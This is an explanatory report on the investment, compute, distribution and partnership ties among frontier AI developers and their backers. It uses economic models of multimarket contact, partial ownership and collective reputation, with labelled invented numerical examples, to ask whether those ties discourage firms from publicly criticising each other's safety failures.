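# Commercial ties between AI firms and their willingness to call out each other's safety failures

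## How AI firms are tied together, and how rivals could hold each other to account

Google and Anthropic both develop general-purpose AI models, Gemini and Claude, and sell them to businesses. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest owners, with a stake of about 14% in June 2026, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). It rents computing capacity to Anthropic and offers Claude alongside Gemini to its cloud customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a summary of the papers Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for computing between April 2026 and July 2033. If Claude caused a serious accident, Google could use it to win customers from Anthropic, but it would also bear part of the loss as a shareholder, and a very large buyer of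 its computing might get into trouble.

Business scholars call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". It is common among AI companies, and it may make a firm less willing to criticise in public the safety failures of a rival it invests in, supplies or depends on. No published study appears to measure that effect in AI. Outsiders can see many of the ties and what firms say in public, but they have to infer any connection between them.

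In this report, a commercial tie is an equity stake, supply contract, distribution deal or partnership between two firms. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety failure can be a harmful incident, a broken safety commitment, or a release without the testing or documentation that the firm had promised or that its peers provide.

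### What peer accountability looks like

Peer accountability is the pressure that firms in one industry put on each other to behave safely. A firm can criticise a rival publicly, for instance in an executive's interview or a published test of the rival's model. It can complain privately, between safety teams or chief executives. It can also refuse to do business. For example, a cloud company can stop offering a model, an investor can decline to put in more money, or a developer can switch to another supplier. Finally, a firm can report what it knows to a regulator.

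A firm's commercial ties to a competitor affect how easily it can use each of these methods. Any firm can publish a statement about a competitor, and one that does no business with the competitor has the least to lose by it. A firm can refuse to deal only if the competitor already has its business or hopes to get it. Private complaint is also easier between partners, because their staff already meet and exchange information. A contract that discourages a firm from criticizing its partner publicly may therefore also help it apply pressure in private.

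This makes the effect hard to measure. Researchers can count public statements, but private complaints and confidential reports to regulators mostly stay hidden unless someone leaks them or a lawsuit reveals them. A firm that never criticises its partner in public may still have said a good deal in private.

### Four kinds of tie

An equity tie gives one firm a share in another's gains and losses. Amazon's holding in Anthropic is among the largest. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Amazon valued the holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026. Of this, $146.2 billion was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $92.5 billion was in non-voting preferred shares. The valuation depends on the method used, and Anthropic recorded the same notes at $15.7 billion less on the same date. Amazon has invested $18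 billion, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). The holding is worth many times that on either valuation, so most of what Amazon could lose if Anthropic's value collapsed is gain on paper.

Compute supply is the second kind of tie. Training and running a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and few companies can supply that many. Under its current contract with Google, for example, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion. If it uses less capacity than that sum would buy, it pays Google the difference.

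In a distribution tie, one firm sells another's product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a cloud marketplace where business customers can choose among models from several developers, and all three offer Claude. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic signs the contract with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee. EconoTimes reported that these marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the marketplaces. Distribution ties can also run through consumer devices, as with Apple's use of Gemini in its assistant Siri.

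Partnership covers joint projects that do not fit the other headings, such as designing a chip together or guaranteeing a partner's debts. In August 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, guaranteed up to $105 billion for an affiliate of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The guarantee relates to the site, power supply and buildings of a data centre in Ohio. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean-language analysis of the industry's financing, adds that Nvidia is the site's exclusive chip supplier. Nvidia also owns OpenAI shares, so their relationship includes three of the four kinds of tie.

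### How often investors and suppliers are the same firms

The widest count comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin of 1 October, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) began with 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to application sellers. They matched investment deals from the database PitchBook with FactSet's records of which firms buy from which, then checked the result by hand. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. By value, 55.2% of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, and 28.7% of the investment made by AI firms went to AI targets.

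Frost and colleagues call an investment relationship "circular" if one of the two firms also supplied the other at any time in those five years. The investor may be the supplier, the customer or both. In 64% of cases the investor was the supplier. Only 16.1% of deals between AI firms met the definition, but these deals were larger on average and made up 46.4% of the value.

The BIS definition of "circular" is broader than the usual journalistic one. Journalists often use the word for a single deal in which an investor gives a company money and the company promises to spend it on the investor's products. The BIS definition also covers a firm that bought shares in 2021 and signed an unrelated supply contract in 2025. The 46.4% figure is therefore not the portion of investment that flows back to investors as sales.

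Both headline percentages are probably too high for another reason. The researchers could see the total value of a funding round but not how much each investor had put in. If a chipmaker contributes $1 billion to a $30 billion round and pension funds contribute the rest, the whole $30 billion counts as investment between AI firms. If the chipmaker also sells to the recipient, all of it counts as circular. The trade records show the existence and direction of a relationship but not its size. The series stops in 2025, so it misses the very large agreements of 2026.

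The count's bigger limitation for studying criticism between rivals is that it does not separate competitors from other trading partners. It counts both a chipmaker that trains no frontier model and a cloud company with a competing one as AI firms that invest and supply. In explaining why suppliers finance their customers, Frost and colleagues note that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its product and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders cannot. Such a supplier might also notice a safety problem sooner than an outsider would, though Frost and colleagues were writing about credit.

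### Inside three contracts

The best evidence on the terms of such relationships is a study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on the companies' answers through September 2024 and on public reports. The staff set out to study the partnerships' effects on competition, and the commissioners disagreed over the result.

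At that time Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money came with a commitment to spend on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion to Google's, and press reports put OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft in the billions. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate. The internal documents indicated that the two were linked for more than one firm, and one list of strategic reasons for a partnership put the chance of a large cloud commitment first. Another company reasoned that its risk was low because it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner failed.

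The contracts also gave investors a voice, to varying degrees. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said regular meetings with stakeholders would, among other things, strengthen collaboration on safety and security. One person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. A partner could use these channels to raise a safety concern without any outsider hearing of it. The FTC staff do not report whether anyone did.

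Exclusivity took several forms. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and both companies reaffirmed this in 2023. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's service. Several agreements restricted what a developer could offer to other cloud companies. According to the FTC staff's summary, moving between clouds and chips can also take a long time for technical reasons, which makes leaving a partner difficult even where the contract allows it.

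Cloud companies also saw their partners' customer counts, weekly revenue trends and plans for future computing needs; one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure. They could also access model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. In at least one partnership, employees spent most of their time working inside the other company, and one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A firm with this much access could be a well-informed critic, but it is tied to its partner closely enough that it might lose that access by speaking up.

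The staff anonymised much of what they found, so a reader usually cannot tell which of the three partnerships contained which right. They warned that a given term may not apply to all three, and they did not present the study as a formal legal or economic analysis. The contracts have also changed since. By August 2026 OpenAI was arranging a data centre in Ohio with an affiliate of SB Energy, part of the Japanese investor SoftBank's group, so Microsoft's old exclusivity can hardly still cover all of OpenAI's supply.

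### The ties in December 2026

Anthropic's stock market filings give newer information on two of the three partnerships, because the company had to disclose what it owed to whom in order to sell shares to the public. It sold them in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, 1% of the company was worth $15 billion.

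The commitments for computing and infrastructure total $895.4 billion, against revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Sean counts $276.2 billion of those commitments as minimum payments to three cloud companies with competing models. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Two years earlier, the FTC's figures were at least $4 billion for Amazon and at least $3 billion for Google. When Anthropic first published its filing on 26 October, the minimum for Google was $114.5 billion. A week later, the company had raised it by nearly $7 billion.

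Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The one exception is a right to cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If Anthropic came to think that Google had released a dangerous model, it could move its computing elsewhere in protest, but it would still owe the minimum payment unless Google's conduct also breached the hosting contract. Until the 2030s, then, refusing to deal with these suppliers is a nearly useless sanction for Anthropic. Its lease with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, is looser because either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

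The partners have influence over Anthropic too, but not through votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners", and those shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Contracts cap Amazon's holding at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own cap. Under this arrangement, Amazon and Google cannot vote out Anthropic's managers over a safety failure, but they can sell their shares, raise the matter in private, or use whatever discretion their contracts leave them over future funding.

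Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google's further funding depends partly on revenue targets, and Google may defer money tied to them. Zinner puts the Google funding at up to $20 billion, while *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives $30 billion, based on the contracts themselves. A safety failure that drove customers away could thus cost Anthropic some of its financing too, even if no partner criticized it. Rijo also describes an unusual loan from Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic. Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes bear interest at 9% a year normally and 13% in what the agreement calls a breach period.

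Headlines often fail to distinguish between these promises. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of the industry's deals, separates signed contracts from letters of intent, which state a plan without binding anyone to it. Reports in July 2026 described $600 billion of financing between Nvidia and OpenAI, but in August the two signed the $105 billion guarantee. Lee traces the same guarantee to an earlier plan for $250 billion. A firm deciding whether to criticise a partner may give unsigned money more weight than its legal standing suggests, because the partner can drop a letter of intent without breaking any contract.

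The main ties of the frontier developers look like this in early December 2026. The first column names the partner and then the developer.

| Partner and developer | Equity or finance | Compute | Distribution | Conditional or unsigned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic | About 14% (June 2026) | At least $121.3bn to 2033 | Vertex AI | $20bn to $30bn more finance | Nolan; Sean; Zinner; Rijo |
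| Amazon, Anthropic | $238.7bn on Amazon's books | At least $110.0bn to 2036 | Bedrock | Up to $15bn more finance | Cape Fear Advisors; Sean; Zinner |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Commitment of up to $5bn | At least $44.9bn to 2033 | Azure | Capacity not yet delivered | Rijo; Sean |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.75bn by October 2024 | Azure | Azure and Copilot | No newer figure | FTC |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Shares; signed guarantee of up to $105bn | Chips for the Ohio site | None | $600bn reported in July, not signed | Lee; Francis |
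| Nvidia, Anthropic | Commitment of up to $10bn | Chips, through cloud companies | None | None listed | Rijo |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | Final $10bn instalment paid in October | Data centre site, through SB Energy | None | None listed | Lee |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | Up to $42bn of notes in place of rent | $161.2bn of equipment leases | None | None listed | Rijo; Rijo |
| SpaceXAI, Anthropic | None | Up to $120.5bn into 2029 | None | Either side can cancel from 2027 | Zinner |

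Microsoft and Nvidia stand out because each has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A scandal at one developer might help the other, so such an investor's gains might roughly offset its losses, but it could lose on both if customers became wary of AI in general. Nvidia's stakes in other companies, not all of them AI developers, rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, according to Lee's reading of its quarterly report. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers while also competing with it.

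Any account of these ties is incomplete. In December 2025 the head of banking supervision at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, complained of connections between AI companies that are "hard to see into from the outside", as quoted in PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*. The BIS made a similar point in its annual report of June 2026, which said that firms often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, according to a summary by Quartz (2026). Even Anthropic's published contracts are heavily redacted, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. US securities rules allow a company to redact information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Readers of the public versions therefore cannot be sure whether partners have also agreed on what they may say about each other.

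Cape Fear Advisors tried to measure the gap by comparing Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Of eighteen ties, counting Google's shares and its cloud contract as two, both sides named the other in only four. Only Anthropic named the other side in eight, only the partner did in four, and neither did in two. The four ties that only the partner named include a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai. This is partly because the prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties use definitions based on voting shares, and the investors that also supply Anthropic hold non-voting shares. Alphabet, which owns about a seventh of Anthropic and has a contract with it worth at least $121.3 billion, refers to it in its filings as "a private company".

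## The case that commercial ties discourage criticism

An AI company might win customers by publicly exposing a competitor's safety failure, but doing so can also hurt the company if it has commercial ties to that competitor. People who argue that such ties discourage criticism believe this harm often outweighs the gain.

Nobody appears to have published the full argument as applied to AI. Its parts come mainly from economists' explanations of why large companies avoid price wars with each other, and from research on firms that own shares in their rivals. Some AI safety advocates have a related worry, that investors and computing suppliers will turn developers into ordinary profit maximisers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers who bear some of the cost of unsafe AI and so will pay more for safer AI. In the model, competition among these customers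 generally raises the developer's spending on safety, but the model does not cover what anyone says about a rival. Extending these arguments from prices and spending to public criticism is an inference.

### The condition for speaking

A firm that cares about its own profit will expose a rival's failure only if

g > pV + aL + c

The gain, g, is what the firm expects to earn by speaking out. Customers may switch to it, engineers may prefer to work for the more careful company, and lawmakers may adopt rules that suit it. If managers care about safety for its own sake, g can also include the amount they would pay to warn the public.

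The retaliation cost is pV, where p is the chance that the criticised firm cuts the tie and V is what the tie is worth to the critic. V is usually much smaller than the price of the contract. If a developer pays a cloud company $1 billion for computing that would cost $1.1 billion elsewhere, the tie is worth $100 million to the developer.

The stake cost is aL, where a is the fraction of the rival the critic owns and L is the loss the criticism causes the rival. If a newspaper would have reported the failure the next day anyway, the critic loses about the same on its stake whether or not it speaks, so L is close to zero. The last term, c, is the spillover cost, which the critic suffers because the public blames the whole industry.

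In an invented example, exposing a rival's failure would earn a firm $50 million and cost it $20 million in spillover. A firm with no tie to the rival would come out $30 million ahead, so it would expose the failure.

Suppose the rival also supplies the firm with computing, on terms worth $100 million a year to the firm. With a discount factor of 0.95, the firm values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. If the benefit starts in a year and continues indefinitely, V is $100 million × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95), or $1.9 billion. A 2% chance of losing that has an expected cost of $38 million. Adding the spillover brings the total to $58 million, which is more than the gain, so the firm stays silent. The firm would break even if the chance of retaliation were $30 million divided by $1.9 billion, or about 1.6%.

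In the final case, the firm has no supply tie but owns 14% of a rival that would lose $500 million if the firm criticized it. The firm's share of that loss is $70 million. It stays silent even if it is certain that the rival will not retaliate, so there is no break-even chance of retaliation. It would speak only if it owned less than 6% of the rival.

| Invented case | Gain | Retaliation cost | Stake cost | Spillover cost | Net result of speaking |
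|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | $50m | $0 | $0 | $20m | +$30m |
| Supply tie, 2% chance of retaliation | $50m | $38m | $0 | $20m | −$8m |
| 14% stake in the rival | $50m | $0 | $70m | $20m | −$40m |

The result for the supply tie depends heavily on how long the tie would have lasted. If only three annual benefits remained, V would be about $271 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 11%. A long and valuable relationship can deter criticism even when retaliation is very unlikely. If partners would punish one critic in fifty, and hardly any firm risks criticizing a partner, outsiders might wait many years to see a single case of retaliation, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that firms do not fear it.

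### Which of the two firms stays quiet

A commercial tie can discourage just one partner from criticising the other. An investor with an equity stake in a developer has a reason to keep quiet about its failures, because the investor shares the loss if criticism hurts the developer. A developer that owns no shares in its investor doesn't face that loss when it criticises the investor. A supply contract mostly discourages criticism from the firm that would find it harder to manage without the other, which is usually the customer when computing is scarce. If Google and Anthropic both kept quiet about each other's failures, Google might be protecting its investment and Anthropic its access to chips.

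Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish financial interest, a shareholder's right to part of a company's profits, from corporate control, the power to decide what the company does. An investor with only a financial interest in a rival has a reason to compete less hard, because taking business from the rival reduces the profits it shares in.

An investor that controls a developer can also stop the developer from criticising it. Suppose a developer would earn $30 million by exposing a failure at an investor that controls it and has a 14% financial interest in it. By forbidding the criticism, the investor gives up only $4.2 million, its share of the profit, and avoids all the damage to its own business. Salop and O'Brien found that, for this kind of reason, control combined with a partial financial interest can harm competition more than a full merger,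 in which the owner would bear the whole cost of holding the company back.

Google's and Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic are an almost purely financial interest. They give both companies a reason not to criticize Anthropic but no power to silence it. FTC staff reported that some of the partnerships they studied entitle the cloud company to part of the developer's revenue. This right works much like a stake, because a scandal that drove away the developer's customers would cost the cloud company money even if it owned no shares.

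A stake restrains some investors more than others. Leaving retaliation aside, an investor gains by speaking if g − c is greater than aL. A 14% owner must therefore earn, after spillover, more than 14 cents for each dollar the rival loses. Google might manage that, since few companies sell frontier models, so a business that stopped using Claude could well choose Gemini. An investor with no competing model would win none of those customers, so its stake gives it a strong reason to keep quiet. Direct competitors are therefore the investors with the most freedom to speak, but the public also has the most reason to doubt their motives.

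A company's market value can also fall by far more than the amount its customers move to competitors. At Anthropic's public offering price, a 1% fall in its value would cost a 14% owner $2.1 billion. If the value fell only because investors were more worried about lawsuits or new regulation, Google would recover little of that loss through extra sales.

Anthropic's contracts with its customers are much looser than its contracts for computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. When one does, Anthropic loses the revenue but still owes most of its computing bill. Anthropic therefore has more reason to avoid offending a large customer than the customer has to avoid offending Anthropic. The cloud companies that resell Claude might also be able to hurt Anthropic as distributors, without affecting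 its supply of computing.

SpaceX and Anthropic could each punish the other's criticism by ending their computing agreement. Under its original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's stock market filing, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*. If the agreement ended, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue, and Anthropic would have to find the computing capacity elsewhere.

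Google is a customer, shareholder and competitor of SpaceX, which develops the AI model Grok. Parsewise, drawing on SpaceX's amended filing, reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 32 months, about $30 billion in all, and owns roughly 5% of the company. If Google publicly attacked Grok's safety, it would risk the value of its SpaceX stake and its relationship with a supplier.

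### How one relationship can enforce restraint in another

Edwards (1955) argued in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* that large companies have an incentive to "live and let live" because their interests touch at many points. A company that attacks a rival at one of these points can expect only a small gain there, and it risks retaliation at all the others.

Edwards listed the kinds of restraint this might produce. A company might decline to undercut a large rival in its home market, turn away the rival's customers even when they ask to switch, or refrain from challenging the rival's patents when it believes they are invalid. The patent example is the closest to the subject of this report, because a challenge would make public a flaw in the rival's position and benefit other firms as well. The company keeps quiet because of business the two have elsewhere. Edwards offered these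 examples as illustrations and admitted having no way to measure how common such behaviour was.

Two American lawyers, Areeda and Turner (1979), applied the idea to mergers in *Conglomerate Mergers*. They wrote that a merger across different industries might bring the same companies into contact in more markets, and that being open to retaliation in more places could discourage them from cutting prices. They did not explain exactly when this would happen. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out the conditions in a model of firms that compete repeatedly.

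*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives a simple numerical version. Two firms sell the same product and split the monopoly profit. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit once, but the price war that follows eliminates all later profit. Half the profit forever is worth at least as much as all of it once if the discount factor, δ, is 0.5 or more, so only firms at least this patient keep the price high.

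Now add a second market in which the discount factor for each round is δ², for instance because the firms set prices there only half as often. High prices survive there only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.707. Firms with a δ of 0.65 would keep prices high in the first market and undercut each other in the second. But if each firm responds to a price cut in either market by cutting prices in both, the two conditions combine into one, δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds for any δ above about 0.618. At 0.65 the firms have more patience than they need in the first market, and this surplus, which economists call "slack", makes up for the shortfall in the second.

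In the AI case, the first market is a computing contract and the second is public criticism. Two developers may each expect to profit from attacking the other's safety record, and that contest alone gives them no reason to stop. But if both earn so much from the computing contract that neither would normally put it at risk, the contract has slack. Each can then hold back from criticism because an attack might spoil the contract, without the two ever discussing it.

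This model of mutual restraint fits safety failures less well than it fits prices. Two airlines can each cut fares on any day, so each can always reciprocate the other's restraint. One AI developer, however, may have three serious incidents in a year while its partner has none. The partner passes up three chances to criticise and gets nothing in return until it has a failure of its own. Such restraint should be easier to sustain between firms that expect to fail about equally often.

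Bernheim and Whinston also found that contact sometimes makes no difference. If the firms and the markets are identical, and returns to scale are constant, meeting in ten markets sustains no more cooperation than meeting in one. A firm that decided to cheat would cheat in all ten at once, so its gain and its punishment would both be ten times larger. In Thomas's notation, adding ten copies of δ ≥ 0.5 gives δ ≥ 0.5 again. So the number of ties between two AI companies is a poor predictor of their silence. The ties must differ from the criticism they are supposed to restrain, so that a surplus of incentive to cooperate in one can make up for a shortfall in the other. A computing contract does differ greatly from a public argument about safety.

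The result that multimarket contact makes no difference also depends on firms valuing every dollar equally. In *On interdependent supergames*, Spagnolo (1999) argued that real firms usually do not, because a loss hurts more when the firm is already doing badly elsewhere. Under that assumption, multimarket contact always makes cooperation easier, and it can sustain cooperation in every market even when no single market could sustain it alone. An AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments may well be in this position. Losing a supplier and a distributor in the same month could hurt it more than losing them in different years.

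Even then, contact only makes restraint possible, because repeated games typically have many stable outcomes and fierce competition is usually one of them. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) therefore estimated how far contact could raise prices, whether or not it did. They showed that contact matters most when each firm is better placed to sustain high prices in a different market. Something similar might hold for a cloud company with plentiful chips and a developer with a more popular model, since each has something the other wants.

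Thomas added the case in which firms cannot tell a rival's price cut from bad luck. Suppose that each of two markets has a one in four chance of a slump that looks like a price cut, and that firms respond with a price war. The probability that cooperation collapses in both markets is 1/16 if firms treat them separately, but 7/16 if they link them, so that a slump in either starts a price war in both. Linking can therefore cost firms more than it earns them.

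Retaliation through a supply contract is much harder to recognise than public criticism, which the critic signs. A late delivery of chips might be a punishment, or the supplier might be short of electricity. If two companies treated every delay as hostile, they would soon be fighting over accidents. Sensible managers therefore have a reason to keep the computing contract separate from the public argument, which weakens the case that the contract will restrain criticism.

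Restraint in one kind of competition might also push rivalry into another. Will (2012), in *Multimarket Contact Posture and Non-Price Competition*, found that US airlines with more multimarket contact competed harder in marketing and customer service. One proposed explanation is that firms cannot easily observe such competition and so cannot agree to limit it. This explanation would not apply well to public criticism, which is in some ways a form of marketing but is easy for rivals to observe.

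These models all treat a company as a single decision-maker. Will notes that the theory requires someone at the top who can see and coordinate all of a firm's dealings with a rival. Research on coopetition gives reasons to doubt that companies always work this way. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff's 1996 book *Co-opetition*, which popularised the term, used game theory to show how firms can create a market together and then compete over shares of it. Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock argued in 2000 that individual employees find it hard to cooperate and compete with the same firm at once, so companies separate the two. They tend to cooperate in activities far from the customer, such as development, and compete in those close to the customer, such as sales.

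A safety researcher who publishes a damaging test of a partner's model may not know about the computing contract, in which case the risk of retaliation does not affect the decision to publish. The risk starts to matter if a lawyer or communications manager must approve the publication, because that person is more likely to know which companies are partners. The theory should therefore fit statements by chief executives better than papers by research teams.

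### Silence without a threat

Some commercial ties can keep a firm quiet even if nobody would retaliate, most plainly those with confidentiality clauses. An engineer who discovered a flaw while working inside a partner company would normally have to keep it confidential, while an outsider who found the same flaw by using the product could publish it. Contracts may therefore prevent the firms that know most about a failure from discussing it, leaving the commentary to firms that know less.

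A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids a company from criticising its partner, even using public facts. The FTC staff's summary of key terms mentions no such clause, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the staff were not looking for one.

People can also link companies. A director on the boards of two companies owes loyalty to both and can hardly support a public attack by one on the other. Engineers who have spent months working with a partner's staff may understand why a test was late and judge the delay less harshly than a stranger would. Their greater knowledge might justify this, but they may also want to protect colleagues they like, and an outsider cannot tell which reason kept them quiet.

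The hope of a future deal can have the same effect before any tie exists. According to FTC staff, the partnerships left open the possibility that the cloud companies would buy the developers outright. A developer that hopes for such an offer, or for an investment in its next funding round, has something to lose by criticising the potential buyer or investor. V in the condition for speaking then includes the expected value of that possible deal.

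Untied firms may also hold back criticism because they hope for a deal, which makes the theory harder to test. If a researcher found little difference in how often tied and untied firms criticise each other, that could mean either that ties have no effect or that both groups are holding back. Studies of prices have a similar problem. Arie, Markovich and Varela (2012), in *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact*, showed that multimarket contact can change what firms sell even if they compete without any tacit understanding, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the pattern alone.

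### When the critic is hard to replace

The most serious objection to the argument concerns p, the probability that a partner will retaliate. Cutting a tie also hurts the firm that cuts it, so a partner will retaliate only if the benefit, such as discouraging other critics, is greater than its own loss. It would be strange, for example, for Google to give up Anthropic's computing payments because an Anthropic executive had criticised Gemini. Retaliation may therefore be least likely where the ties are largest, in which case a bigger contract need not produce more silence.

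This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies would cancel major contracts over a critical statement. But it does not affect the stake cost, which an investor pays even if the rival does nothing, or rule out smaller punishments. Edwards described how suppliers treat large and small customers differently when goods are scarce. Favoured customers get earlier deliveries, the best quality and more generous credit. A computing supplier could similarly move a critic down the queue at little cost to itself.

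Smaller punishments also deter less. In the invented example, suppose the supplier would never end the contract but might make it 5% less valuable. The critic would then risk losing $95 million instead of $1.9 billion, and it would stay silent only if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 32%.

The scarcity of computing capacity makes this kind of punishment more plausible in AI than in most industries. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes distinguishes capacity that a company has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. When a data centre opens late, its owner may have to decide which customers wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and expects it to need more computing than it has ordered. Anthropic could pay another supplier a higher price, but it could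 not make that supplier's data centre open sooner.

The objection also applies only to some critics. Google and Anthropic would find each other hard to replace, but a cloud company could lose a small developer with little harm to its business. Edwards made the same point about conglomerates, which could hurt a small company "without being hurt". If ties discourage criticism mainly through retaliation, the effect should be strongest among small firms that depend on one large partner.

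Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by spreading its computing across several, which Rolfes thinks gives it more room for error than smaller developers have. This strategy lowers the value of each tie but gives the company ties to more rivals. If the firm in the invented example divided its $1.9 billion relationship equally among five suppliers, each tie would be worth $380 million. It could then criticise any one of them as long as the chance of retaliation was below about 8%, compared with 1.6% before, but it would have to weigh that risk for five companies instead of one.

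## The case that a shared reputation keeps firms quiet

A company with no commercial tie to a rival can still lose by publicising the rival's failures. Many people who hear that an AI model helped someone build a weapon will not remember which company made the model. They may trust AI less in general, and every developer may then lose customers or face stricter laws. This loss to the company that speaks is the spillover cost, c, in the condition for speaking. If c is large enough, it could explain silence that might otherwise seem to result from investments and computing contracts.

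In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". It said this could hurt Anthropic even if its own models did no harm. Ortutay (2026) quotes the passage in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

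Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages. The passage is good evidence that Anthropic recognises the risk, but it includes no estimate of the risk's size and does not mention criticism of rivals. Anthropic also warned that losing one large customer could hurt it. Ortutay names SpaceX and Microsoft among its large customers, and both develop their own AI models. Anthropic's list therefore contains two possible reasons to stay quiet about rivals, one based on shared reputation and the other on commercial ties.

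### Why outsiders judge a firm by its peers

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) is a first attempt to model how a group's reputation arises from its members' behaviour. Outsiders see only part of any member's record, so they also judge the member by the group's record. The group's reputation would not matter if outsiders could see everything each member had done, but they must see something for members to have a reason to protect it.

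In Tirole's 1993 working paper, a supplier meets a new buyer in every period. The buyer offers it either a big job or a small one, and the supplier then decides whether to cheat. The buyer earns H from a big job done honestly and D if the supplier cheats. The small job brings h or d. The big job is better if all goes well and worse if it does not, so H > h > d > D. If p is the probability that the supplier will behave, the buyer should offer the big job when

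p ≥ (d − D) / [(H − h) + (d − D)]

With invented payoffs of 100, 60, 40 and 0 for H, h, d and D, the buyer needs p to be at least 50%.

Suppose that 20 suppliers in 100 never cheat, 20 always do, and 60 are opportunists, who cheat if it pays. Suppose also that a buyer finds out about half of those that have cheated. This population can settle into either of two patterns. In one, the opportunists behave, so 90 suppliers look clean and 80 of them (89%) will do the job honestly. Buyers therefore offer big jobs to anyone who looks clean. In the other, the opportunists cheat, so only 60 suppliers look clean and only 20 of them (33%) are honest. Buyers therefore offer small jobs to everyone, and since a clean record then gains an opportunist nothing, it may as well cheat.

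In the trusting pattern, an opportunist compares what it gains by cheating, G, with what it may lose later. A big job is worth B to it and a small one b. If buyers discover a past cheat with the same probability, x, however often the supplier has cheated, it stays honest when

G ≤ δx(B − b)

where δ is the discount factor, adjusted for the chance that the supplier leaves the market. With δ at 0.9, x at 0.5 and a difference of 10 between the jobs, it resists any temptation worth up to 4.5.

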